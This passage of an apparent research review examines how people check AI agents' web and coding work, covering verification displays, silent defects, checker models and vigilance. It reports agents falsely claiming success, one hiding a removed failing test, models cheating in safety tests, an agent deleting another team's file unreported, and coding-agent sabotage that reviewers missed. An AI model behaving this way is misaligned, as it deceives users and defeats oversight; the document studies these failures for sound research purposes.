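Users can view the pages side by side or one at a time, and can click and type on any of them. In one example, the agent looked for the cheapest student apartment in Highland Park instead of Detroit. The user can correct the location on the page, and the student filter and price sorting stay in place. An ordinary link to the site might lose those settings.

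Two of the researchers labelled the pages by hand to test HANSEL's selection. Of the 227 pages it chose, 80 percent were ones that people needed, and it missed 14 percent of the needed pages. Most of the highlights were valid (446 of 532), but some referred to text that wasn't visible on the page because the model's output presented its own reasoning as page content. Prices and other details on a live page may also have changed since the agent's visit.

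A user who sees an empty display at least knows that the answer needs checking. For example, one agent answered from memory when asked for a wheelchair-accessible bar near a Philadelphia museum, so there was no page to show as evidence.

Fourteen people from a university tested HANSEL on eight tasks, including a membership calculation for the Seattle Children's Museum. They alternated between HANSEL and a display with the agent's answer and links to its sources. Both displays included the full list of the agent's steps. Half of the agent's answers were wrong. Participants had five minutes to submit the correct answer themselves, which is harder than judging whether the agent's answer was right.

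| Measure | Source links | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for correct submissions | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Correct submissions | 42 of 56 (75%) | 46 of 56 (82%) |
| Agent's wrong answers put right | 17 of 28 (61%) | 19 of 28 (68%) |
| Agent's right answers kept | 25 of 28 (89%) | 27 of 28 (96%) |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.82 | 6.05 |

The time saving is well supported. After allowing for differences between tasks and between people, it was 43 seconds for correct submissions and 45 seconds for all submissions. People also reported less effort. The difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29).

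Screen recordings show that when using source links, people often repeated the agent's steps in their own browser, which may account for the time they spent. They finished without leaving the interface in only 2 of 42 correct submissions, compared with 23 of 46 with HANSEL.

Participants' confidence rose by more than a point, although they still missed nearly a third of the agent's wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues don't report confidence ratings separately for the missed answers. They did see some participants accept an answer after checking that the agent had taken the expected actions, but not whether those actions were correct. People made a similar mistake with the flowchart.

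Participants were probably more careful than usual, since a researcher was present and had asked for correct answers. The agent runs came from o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, both 2025 models, and newer agents may make fewer errors or errors that are harder to spot.

### Lapses that people don't notice

People may not realise that they have stopped checking properly. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users for *Looks Fine to Me*. Some skipped checks on purpose when little was at stake. Others recognised a lapse only later, including one who became more careful after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

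The researchers then gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with a coding agent to write the code. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed an automatic test in two, and passed the test but contained a silent defect in the other two. Participants had been told that the test covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 percent. In 79 percent of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

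Almost everyone did some checking beyond the automatic test. The 43 misses show where it broke down:

| What happened | Misses |
|---|---|
| The person relied on the automatic test alone | 6 |
| They made only general checks, such as asking the agent to "check" the code | 23 |
| They tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| They produced evidence of the defect and misread it | 5 |
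| They recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

In a billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. For the aquarium, a general check such as repeating the subtraction would pass. The equivalent of the refund test would be to tick the resident box and see whether the price changes.

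People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they had caught a defect. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a somewhat better guide, averaging 4.1 on a five-point scale for defects they caught and 3.5 for those they missed. Asking users what they checked may therefore be more useful than asking how sure they are.

Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that software should explain what a passed test does and doesn't establish, point out untested requirements, and help people design a revealing test. They didn't evaluate any remedy, but this advice fits the breakdown above, since more than half of the misses involved checks that were too general.

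In the same experiment, seeing a visible failure may have made participants more alert. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and the overall catch rate was about the same before and after a visible failure, so any effect was probably brief.

The share of silent defects fixed also rose from 28 percent in the first three tasks to 51 percent in the last three, after people had seen the results of their first three solutions. Practice could explain some of the improvement, but seeing one's own missed errors might work better than a general warning that agents make mistakes.

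Skill also mattered, with beginners fixing 17 percent of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixing 57 percent. Expertise may help less on the web, because a parent who is good at online shopping may still know nothing about a particular aquarium's pricing rules.

### Agreement and disagreement

The two fairest tests of a new display, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study and HANSEL, gave similar results. Across both studies, people dealt correctly with 30 of 52 wrong answers using the ordinary displays and 32 of 52 using the new ones. The combined count is rough because one study asked people to spot errors and the other asked them to correct errors, but there is no sign of a large improvement. In both studies, people worked faster and felt more confident with the new displays.

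Programmers who fixed a silent defect spent nearly twice as long on the task as those who missed one (10.8 minutes compared with 5.8), but HANSEL cut checking time without any apparent loss of accuracy. These results probably differ because checking involves both finding the relevant page and thinking about what could be wrong with it. A good display shortens the search. People could use the time they save to think harder, but in these studies they mostly seem to have finished sooner.

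The specification also slowed people down in the second study, but a revised version sped them up in the third. Linking each requirement to the trace may explain the change, though the tasks and the underlying model were also different.

The list of assumptions might fill a gap in HANSEL's approach. HANSEL takes its evidence from the pages and settings the agent used, so it wouldn't show the resident price, which the agent never reached. It might open the ticket page with the residency box empty, but the parent would still have to realise that the box mattered. A stated assumption about residency would be harder to miss. Two participants in the second study did find errors through the assumptions, but none of the studies tested the list on its own.

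### When the right answer changes

All the controlled tests needed answers that were clearly right or wrong. Real requests are often less definite, and the first study shows that people's idea of a correct answer can change as they see results.

Of the three participants who noticed the estimated youth price, one wanted to handle the aquarium's date-based prices by using the average, one the highest, and one the weekend price. Suppose, with invented figures, that a family's visit costs $95 on average and $110 at most, and the pass costs $250. Over four visits, the pass saves 4 × $95 − $250 = $130 using the average price and 4 × $110 − $250 = $190 using the highest. Both answers to the original question are correct, and a parent might choose between them only after learning that prices vary.

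Five people added items to their food order after seeing the menu. Three changed the output format they had requested. Another participant turned the order into a comparison of several vendors when the restaurant's site had technical problems.

When a task leaves a detail unstated, benchmarks tend to assume whatever is easiest to enter. In a task about shipping prices, the official answer assumes that the parcel isn't going to a home address, because a home address would require ticking a box. An agent can match that answer and still be wrong for most people sending a parcel to a friend.

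Better models won't remove the need to check the agent's assumptions, because users are partly working out what they want. In the third study, three participants disagreed with some of the agent's assumptions and would have changed them to suit their own purposes. Others asked to edit the requirements and have the agent adjust its work, which would let them use the display to direct the agent as well as to review what it did.

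### Checking an agent's work without sight

Highlights, coloured ticks and screenshots rely on sight. Blind people generally use a screen reader, which reads the page aloud or sends its content to a braille display.

*More Than Just Access* (2026), an interview study, found that blind and low-vision people generally couldn't verify an AI's descriptions for themselves. They caught errors most easily when they already knew something about the subject, as when one participant spotted a wrong measurement. They are therefore least able to catch errors when they have no other source of information, which is often why they turned to AI.

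Other ways of checking take time or depend on someone else. For important matters such as medication labels, participants in *Say It My Way* (2026) preferred to ask a sighted person or compare several AI tools. They were also more confident in an answer when they got it twice, though a tool can repeat its mistake. In *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026), a study of technical help from AI and online forums, blind users described having to carry out each suggested step, interpret the result through a screen reader, and often undo it. They wanted uncertainty to be flagged in answers, and they liked lists because a screen reader can jump from one item to the next.

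A record of the agent's steps isn't enough to help people catch errors. The agent in Peng and colleagues' field study gave a numbered list of its reasoning and actions, but participants still had trouble following it and looked for other ways to detect errors. Morae therefore times its sound cues to match each action and lets users verify the outcome at the end.

In *Are We There Yet?* (2026), Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues gave eight blind people a desktop agent for three weeks. The agent, which ran on GPT-5, fully carried out 52.5 percent of their 1,258 commands and partly carried out another 34 percent. Partial results are particularly awkward to check without sight. The agent was asked to save a Word document as a PDF, for example, and chose the right format but never pressed the final "Save" button. When asked for custom margins, it wrongly reported that Word had no such option.

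Participants wanted the agent to explain what had changed, confirm its assumptions and ask before doing anything hard to undo. Often they wanted to know where they were, what options they had and what to do next so that they could carry on themselves, rather than have the agent do the whole task.

*Navigation Alone Is Not Enough* (Patapati, 2026) turns some of these needs into a benchmark. The agent must explain each step in language that makes sense to someone who can't see the screen, and must not claim that something has changed before it can observe the change. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best of three Google models tested, succeeded on 44 percent of 25 tasks. An automatic scorer rated the explanations, so it is still unknown whether they would help blind people catch errors.

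For the aquarium task, a useful explanation could be short: the total covers four visits, the resident box is empty, and the youth price is an estimate.

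## Can the agent check its own answer?

Suppose the agent tells the aquarium family that a pass would save them $130. A parent who doubts the figure can ask the same agent a follow-up question, send it back to the website, or give its trace to a separate model to check.

In Magentic-UI, the parent types a follow-up into the chat. Mozannar and colleagues built the system to reply at once if it can do so without new agent actions. Otherwise it draws up a new plan that takes the earlier task into account, and the parent has to accept that plan too. "Which price did you use for the five-year-old?" can be answered from the existing record, while "What would it cost with the resident box ticked?" requires another visit to the site. "Are you sure?" might get either response, so a parent who wants the agent to look again should say so.

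### Why the agent has to look again

Rereading the record can expose some errors. If the agent noted that the youth price was an estimate but left this out of its answer, a follow-up question or a checking model could reveal the omission.

Other errors leave no sign in the record. Suppose an agent clicks "Add to basket" and the page displays "Added". The shop may have saved the item, or its server may have failed. If the agent looked no further, the trace is the same in both cases, and so is the chance that a checker who reads only the trace will pass it:

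P(pass | trace, item saved) = P(pass | trace, item not saved)

A better model doesn't solve this problem. It can be stricter and reject both runs, or more lenient and pass both, but it can't tell them apart without opening the basket.

The new visit also has to produce new evidence. If the agent reopens the aquarium's ticket page and leaves the resident box empty again, it will find the same price and probably report that the total was right.

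### BreakingWeb

*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents cope with problems on a website. Its benchmark, BreakingWeb, has 519 tasks on seven test sites, including a shop, an email service and a share-trading site. Each agent does each task twice, once on the normal site and once after the researchers have made a single change to it. The change might be an added near-identical product, a server error, or a "Saved" message when the site has saved nothing.

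The instruction and the goal stay the same. The researchers used only changes that an agent could detect and work around in a few extra steps. A program then checks the site's stored data, whatever the page displays. An agent that has to mark five invoice emails as read fails if it marks only four or also marks an unrelated message.

The last column gives the share of runs on changed sites that had failed, out of those the agent declared finished.

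| | Success, normal site | Success, changed site | Declared finished but failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1% | 44.5% | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.2% | 42.6% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.3% | 35.1% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.5% | 31.6% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.3% | 28.1% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 33.1% | 15.2% | 85% |
| People, first attempt (140 tasks) | 76.4% | 66.4% | – |

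The changes lowered the agents' scores by 22.9 percentage points on average and people's by 10.0. People lost only 5.7 points when they repeated a task straight away, but the first attempt is the fairer comparison because the agents had no practice either.

Four of the six agents reported finishing the task in 99 to 100 percent of their runs on changed sites, so users could learn almost nothing from these reports. Opus and Sonnet reported finishing in only about 65 percent of runs, but their reports were no more reliable. The researchers had changed the sites to cause trouble, and these rates would be lower in ordinary use. The models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier.

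In 75 percent of the failures that Yin and colleagues classified, the agent declared the run finished while a required change was missing. They left out 250 failed runs, most of which ended without the agent declaring it had finished. Including those runs lowers the share to about two-thirds.

False success messages harmed performance the most. Agents failed 70 percent of the 504 runs in which the site reported success without saving anything. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a false confirmation, and stopped without checking the order's status. The agents already had standing instructions to verify that the task was complete before reporting back, so a general reminder to check doesn't seem to be enough.

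Sometimes the evidence against the agent's answer was on the page it was viewing. Gemini 3.1 Pro had to sell all the shares in the worst-performing holding and spend the proceeds on the best-performing one. After two server errors, the site accepted its orders but marked them "pending". Gemini reported that it had "successfully sold all 92 shares", but no trade went through.

In another case, Opus 4.7 had to order the best-value household item with a five-star rating. It sorted the products by rating, bought the first and reported it as the highest-rated, although near-identical products on the same page had the same rating. This failure is less clear-cut than the share sale because "best value" is partly a matter of judgement. A careful checker could have found the problem in both cases by reading the trace, without revisiting the site.

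### Agents that overstate success

Agents also report false success on software that nobody has tampered with. *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026) examined 125 failures by ParaGUI, a system that splits a computer task among several agents working in parallel. The system reported success in 111 of them. Most of these false reports began with a mistake by one of the agents doing the work, but 30 percent came from how the system divided the task or combined the results. An orchestrator that relies on its agents' reports could pass such errors on to the user.

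*GUI vs. CLI* (2026) reports that agents often complete a plausible series of clicks, take the screen's feedback as proof of success, and stop without opening the exported file or checking the saved setting.

How often a failed run ends in a false report depends heavily on the task. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) classified 1,730 customer-service runs in which eight models had failed. Agents falsely reported success in 36 percent and admitted failure in 44 percent, and the rest were ambiguous. False reports made up 45 percent of failures for airlines and 47 percent for shops, but only 3 percent for telecoms. Perhaps a phone that still doesn't work is easier to notice than an incorrect refund.

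Severe cases seem to be much rarer in real use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2 percent of 8,600 coding sessions. That percentage includes successful sessions, so it isn't comparable with the share of failures above. In one session, an agent said it had converted a set of tests, although it had noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing one.

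That agent left out a relevant fact it had, while Gemini seems to have misread what "pending" meant. Opening the test file or the account would expose either problem. Asking the agent a follow-up question is less reliable, because it has to recognise what it did wrong and admit it. The UK's AI Security Institute asked models about banned shortcuts they had taken in cybersecurity tests. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the models called the behaviour wrong less than half the time.

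Newer models vary widely in how often they cheat. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests from December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent, averaged over 25 scenarios.

Only part of this concerns how agents report their results. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up storage space. It deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without filing a report, which would have given the user a false impression of the result. But an agent misled by a false "Saved" message isn't cheating, so a low cheating score doesn't establish that an agent's reports are accurate.

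### Separate checking models

*VLAA-GUI* (2026) has the agent turn the request into a list of conditions it can observe on the screen. The agent may stop only when all of them hold and the screen is stable. A separate model then judges whether the task is complete, since the agent draws its list from the opening instruction and can leave out a requirement.

The most detailed evidence on checkers of browser tasks comes from Microsoft's Universal Verifier, which Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*. It works on a finished trace:

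1. It writes a list of criteria from the request alone, so that it can't fit them to what the agent happened to do.
2. It rates every screenshot for relevance to each criterion, and examines the most relevant ones closely.
3. It scores the criteria from the agent's log, then scores them again with the screenshots. If the two conflict, the screenshots count for more than the agent's claims.
4. It looks for side effects that the user didn't request, such as an extra item in the basket.
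5. It judges whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

Rosset and colleagues compared it with two older checkers on 140 runs labelled by their own experts and 106 labelled by outside annotators. A false pass is a run that a checker accepted but people judged a failure, and a false alarm is one that a checker rejected but people judged a success.

| Checker and model | False passes, 140 runs | False passes, 106 runs | False alarms, 140 runs | False alarms, 106 runs |
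|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 60% | 24% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 28% | 44% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 40% | 33% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 26% | 57% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 8% | 32% | 31% |

With a newer model, the older checkers accepted fewer failed runs but rejected more successful ones. The Universal Verifier accepts the fewest failed runs on both sets, which seems to be due to its design as well as its model. But it still rejects nearly a third of successful runs.

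The researchers also report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. The verifier's kappa with people was 0.64 on the 140 runs and 0.58 on the 106. Kappa between pairs of outside annotators was 0.53 to 0.57, so the verifier agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. That is a fairly modest standard, because people often disagree about whether a web task succeeded.

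The false alarm rate may also be higher than the 31 percent in the table. The outside annotators judged each run twice, before and after seeing the verifier's verdict and reasons. The verifier rejected 62 percent of the runs they passed the first time and 35 percent of those they passed the second time, which is much closer to the table's figure. The annotators changed 16.6 percent of their judgements, nearly always from success to failure. Rosset and colleagues say that the verifier had found failures the annotators missed. That is probably true of many of the changed judgements, but some annotators may simply have deferred to the verifier.

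All 246 runs came from Fara-7B, a small agent from 2025. A stronger agent may make mistakes that are harder to find.

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested several language models as checkers on 292 web runs, giving them page text but no screenshots. When the models judged a run successful, they were right 77 to 89 percent of the time, but they recognised only 35 to 65 percent of the successful runs. They were poor at detecting side effects, with F1 scores of 27 to 34 percent, though only 19 runs had side effects.

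*CUA-Universe* (2026) gives a more favourable result for tasks in 16 applications. People judged that 475 of the 480 runs its checker accepted were fully successful, as were only 25 of the 480 it rejected. These figures are shares of the checker's verdicts, so they aren't directly comparable with the Universal Verifier's rates.

### How many accepted answers are wrong?

The number of wrong answers that reach the user depends on the agent as well as the checker. If the agent is wrong in a share *e* of tasks, and the checker has a false-pass rate *f* and a false-alarm rate *g*, then

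share of accepted answers that are wrong = e × f / (e × f + (1 − e) × (1 − g))

*OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that agents using leading models failed to fully complete about 40 percent of 100 everyday tasks in ShellBench, a test from November 2026. If a browser agent gave 40 wrong answers and 60 right ones, the Universal Verifier, at its rates from the 106 outside runs, would accept 3.2 of the wrong answers (8 percent) and 41.4 of the right ones (69 percent). About 7 percent of the accepted answers would then be wrong, compared with 40 percent without a checker.

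| Agent's error rate | Checker | Accepted answers that are wrong | Rejected answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 31% | 31% |
| 40% | Universal Verifier | 7% | 34% |
| 10% | WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 7% | 73% |
| 10% | Universal Verifier | 1% | 75% |

The older checker would need an agent that is wrong only 10 percent of the time to match what the Universal Verifier achieves with one that is wrong 40 percent of the time. But as the agent improves, most of the Universal Verifier's rejections become mistaken. At a 10 percent error rate, it would reject 37 answers in 100, and 28 of those 37 would be right. Users might reasonably start to ignore it, just as they might stop reading approval requests.

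The calculation also leaves out errors that don't show in the trace. The annotators judged the same recorded runs as the checker, so they too would have marked a convincing false "Saved" message as a success. If 5 of the 40 wrong answers looked exactly like right ones, the checker would accept them at the same rate as right answers, 69 percent, and the share of accepted answers that are wrong would rise from 7 to 13 percent. Only a checker that went back to the site could lower that share.

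### Which checks need the user?

A machine can take over checks that have a definite answer and rely on evidence it can access. In the aquarium example, it can redo the subtraction, confirm that the total covers four visits, and compare each price with the official page. After a purchase, it can look for the order in the account.

Even a simple check can be too strict. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a test script that rejected an image because the agent had named it "Mount Huashan.jpg", which wasn't on the script's list of acceptable names. A checking model can also be too strict. Rosset and colleagues found that models often added criteria the user had never mentioned.

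Other verdicts depend on what the user would accept. If someone asks for a table through the booking site Resy and the agent books the same table through OpenTable, one person won't care and another may have wanted to use a Resy account. For such cases, Rosset and colleagues assumed that users care mainly about their primary purpose, will forgive rounding $5.95 to $6, and won't forgive a warranty they didn't ask for. These defaults are sensible, but a checker that applies them is predicting the user's opinion.

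A checker can't find out from the aquarium's site where the family lives, but it could open the ticket page, price the visits with the resident box ticked and unticked, and give the parents both totals. It can't decide for them whether an estimated youth price is good enough, or whether to use average or weekend prices.

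## Does sharing a task save work?

Sharing a task saves the user work only if stating it, supervising the agent and repairing the result take less time than doing the task by hand. The user's time adds up roughly as

user's time = s + w + q + a + c + e × r

where s is the time it takes to state the task, w is watching, q is answering questions, a is approving plans and actions, and c is checking the result. The last term covers repairs: e is the chance that the user finds something to fix, and r is how long the fix takes.

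Suppose a parent could work out the aquarium saving by hand in 11 minutes, and the agent takes 6. With invented figures, in minutes, the account might look like this:

| | Parent watches throughout | Parent leaves and checks at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the task | 1 | 1 |
| Watching | 6 | 0 |
| Answering a question | 1 | 1 |
| Approving the plan | 1 | 1 |
| Checking the result | 2 | 4 |
| Repairing it | 10% × 10 = 1 | 30% × 10 = 3 |
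| Total | 12 | 10 |

The parent who watches the agent spends a minute more than they would working by hand, while the parent who leaves saves a minute. Watching takes 6 minutes here and saves only 4, by catching some mistakes early and shortening the final check. It can easily take more of a person's time than any other part of the task. On the standard tasks in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, the agent's actions took an average of 93.1 seconds and the person's took 23.9, so anyone who stayed at the screen spent about four-fifths of the session watching.

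The parent who leaves spends 7 + 10e minutes, so the agent stops saving time once e reaches 40 percent. In ShellBench, the November 2026 test, agents using leading models failed to fully complete about 40 percent of everyday tasks.

Sharing a bigger task can save more time, because the user states it only once. Comparing passes at six attractions might take 66 minutes by hand. If the parent spends 3 minutes on the request, the question and the plan, then has to check and repair six results, the total is 3 + 24 + 18 = 45 minutes, of which checking and repairing take 42.

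By this account, users also save time when they miss errors. A parent who overlooks half of the agent's mistakes spends 8.5 minutes instead of 10, and one who skips the check spends 3. Saving time matters little unless the answer is about as good as the one the user would have found alone.

### Several tasks at once

A user can start another agent while the first one works. This fills time they would have spent waiting, but it doesn't reduce the attention each task needs. Three tasks like the aquarium one would still take 30 minutes of the parent's time, compared with 33 by hand. If the parent returns to each task three times and needs half a minute each time to remember where it stood, the total rises to 34.5 minutes, which is longer than doing the tasks by hand.

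The number of agents one person can keep busy is about

n = (t + u) / u

where t is how long an agent works without needing the user, and u is the user's time per task. With 6 minutes of agent time and 10 of the parent's, n is 1.6, so even a second agent would spend part of its time waiting. If each job ran for 30 minutes and still needed only 10 minutes of attention, one person could keep four agents busy. Running agents in parallel therefore suits long jobs that are quick to check.

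In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced users of coding agents at Microsoft, most of whom typically ran three sessions at once. They often started another session because they were waiting for the first. They also failed to notice when agents had stalled or needed input, and lost track of which session was doing what. One said that with five or six agents running they were "pretty much always answering questions from the machine".

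Long and colleagues then built a tool with a planning view, a log and a dashboard that shows which agents need attention. In a test with 16 developers, it raised the rate of completed tasks by 63 percent, and people supervised one more agent at their busiest. They didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting an agent. The tool seems to have helped them keep agents working, but the test doesn't establish that they caught more mistakes.

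*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for when agents produce more than people can review, and says this can happen unnoticed long before anything visibly fails.

### Person alone, agent alone, or both

In the CowPilot paper, Huq and colleagues compared all three arrangements on 27 tasks from the WebArena benchmark. Three of the paper's authors acted as users.

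| | Success | Agent's actions per task | Person's actions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 5.5 | 0 |
| GPT-4o with a person | 95% | 6.4 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 4% | 7.0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with a person | 81% | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Person alone | 89% | 0 | 9.9 |

When people used CowPilot with GPT-4o, they took 15.2 percent of the actions, about a ninth as many as when they worked alone. But the pair completed fewer than two more tasks out of 27 than a person alone, and these users knew the tool unusually well. The comparison also counts actions rather than minutes, so it leaves out the time users had to spend watching the agent take the other 84.8 percent.

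A poor agent can apparently reduce a person's work but lower the quality of the result. With the much weaker Llama model, the person took fewer than half as many actions as when working alone, but the pair did worse than the person alone.

*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) covers tasks with less clear-cut answers: planning a trip, analysing tables of data, and writing the related-work section of a research paper. Ninety-nine people completed 150 of these tasks with a GPT-4o agent. They preferred the joint result to an autonomous agent's for 86 percent of trip plans, 74 percent of data analyses and 66 percent of related-work sections.

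People may favour work they helped produce. The autonomous agent also had only the opening request to work from. There was no comparison with people working alone, so the preferences don't show whether sharing saved anyone effort. On the related-work task, sharing may not have saved much effort, since users often had to give instructions step by step. They rated that experience 3.06 out of 5.

With simulated users and a limit of 30 steps, user-agent pairs finished fewer tasks than agents working alone, often because the agent ignored messages, but the results they delivered were usually better. On trip planning with GPT-4o, the share of plans delivered fell from 87.3 to 73.5 percent, while the average score of a delivered plan rose from 0.591 to 0.667 out of 1. If undelivered plans count as zero, the overall average falls from 0.52 to 0.49 with GPT-4o but rises from 0.57 to 0.64 with Claude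 3.5 Sonnet. Real users got every task finished, which Shao and colleagues attribute to their persistence, though persisting also takes work from the user.

### When the pair does worse than the better partner

Across many kinds of work, people with AI tend to do better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two is better. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments. The average effect was g = 0.64 compared with people alone, and −0.23 compared with the better of person and AI. (This is Hedges' g again.)

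Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, but the pattern has held for generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) reported averages of 0.53 and −0.35 from 420 papers. AI agents did most of the searching and data extraction for this update, and only 171 of its 1,955 effects include a result for the AI alone, so the second average is less certain than the size of the collection suggests.

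The outcome depends heavily on who is stronger. In the 2024 analysis, pairs beat both partners when the person was better alone (g = 0.46) and fell short of the AI when the AI was better (−0.54). One set of experiments shows both patterns:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

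Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to overrule it.

In more than 95 percent of the systems studied, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. A user who reviews a finished answer is in much the same position, so the finding applies fairly directly to answer checking. If an agent reads price tables more reliably than the parent does, the parent's corrections could make the total less accurate. The finding applies much less to facts that only the user has, such as where the family lives, because the agent can't know them better than the parent does.

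CowPilot's results fit the pattern, since the person alone did far better than GPT-4o and the pair did better still. As agents overtake people at browsing, users may do better to supply what they know and leave the clicking to the agent. In the 2026 analysis, pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work, which gives this some support. That is only an association, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed from the rest in other ways.

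Feedback may also matter. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the studies behind the 2024 paper. Explanations from the AI were associated with better teamwork when people also learned whether their answers were right, and with worse teamwork when they didn't. A browser user rarely gets that feedback, and the aquarium family, for example, may never find out that their figure was wrong.

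### How much review does an agent need?

If an agent can tell which of its answers are doubtful, the user can check those and accept the rest. The reliability of the whole arrangement is then

R = k × x + (1 − k) × h

where k is the share of answers accepted without review, x is how often those are right, and h is how often a review ends in a right answer.

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applied this to 16 AI systems and 750 audits of patient records. In one type of audit, the agent decides whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. It also states its confidence, and any answer below a chosen level goes to a human reviewer. The researchers set the level on half the cases, aiming for 76 percent reliability, and tested it on the other half. The third column below is calculated from the paper's other figures.

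| System | Right when working alone | Right among accepted answers | Answers needing review | Weakest reviewers that would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 78% | 39.2% | 80.5% right |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 84% | 29.6% | 67.7% right |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 66.4% | 83% | 61.9% | 75.2% right |
| MiniMax M3 | 66.4% | 76% | 33.9% | 85.1% right |

The success rates of GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 working alone were only 0.3 points apart, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more review. Sonnet 5's confidence predicted its mistakes better. A user choosing between two browser agents could therefore learn more from how well each agent's confidence predicts its errors than from a small difference in success rates.

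The exact percentages are less informative. The researchers built in a safety margin, so the estimated reliability was 83 percent for GPT-5.4 and 86 percent for Sonnet, well above the target. Some systems also use only a few confidence levels, so the amount of review changes in large steps. Qwen's confidence was a better guide than MiniMax's, but Qwen needed nearly twice as much review because its nearest usable setting overshot the target.

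No one reviewed the escalated cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90 percent right, and the last column shows how far that rate could fall before a system missed the target. For comparison, people in the HANSEL study got 75 percent of web tasks right with ordinary source links. The tasks are very different, but at that rate Sonnet would still meet the target and GPT-5.4 would not.

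Stated confidence also can't flag an assumption the agent never noticed, such as where the family lives.

### Why watching is hard

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes this problem in industrial plants and aircraft, where designers automate a job because a machine does it better, then ask a person to make sure the machine is working. Bainbridge argued that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens.

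The half-hour figure comes from Mackworth's research on radar operators. *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time* notes that the decline was clearest after 30 minutes of a two-hour task, but that later studies found it within five minutes when the task was demanding enough. The review *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* cites a 15 percent fall in detection over 30 minutes of monotonous work.

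Most browser tasks take well under half an hour, so the rarity of mistakes may matter more than how long the user watches. People respond more slowly to rare targets and miss more of them, and the effect grows with time, according to *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur*. An agent's mistakes therefore become harder for its user to catch as it makes fewer of them.

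Researchers disagree about why attention declines. The task may be tiring or dull, or people may decide that their effort is worth more elsewhere. Rann and Almor (2025), in *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, had 123 people track a target in a driving simulator while responding to signals for about 12 minutes. The declines varied between measures and with the pace of the signals, and the researchers concluded that all three explanations contribute. The last seems especially relevant to a parent at home, who has many other things they could be doing.

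Someone who stops watching also loses track of the task. Bainbridge describes plant operators who arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process before taking control. A browser user who returns to solve a CAPTCHA has no such preparation. Watching closely can also hurt performance. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which operators did worse with a computer's help, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

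### Alerts, summaries and undo

Bainbridge's main remedy was the alarm, so that people don't have to watch for rare events. Browser agents often have the evidence needed to trigger one. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude examine 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. In 72 percent of the runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on it. A separate checker could turn some of that evidence into an alert.

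The user still has to take the alert seriously. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94 percent missed sabotage by a coding agent. Even with explicit warnings, 56 percent accepted the malicious code. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending a tired reviewer more actions to check can be less safe than sending fewer.

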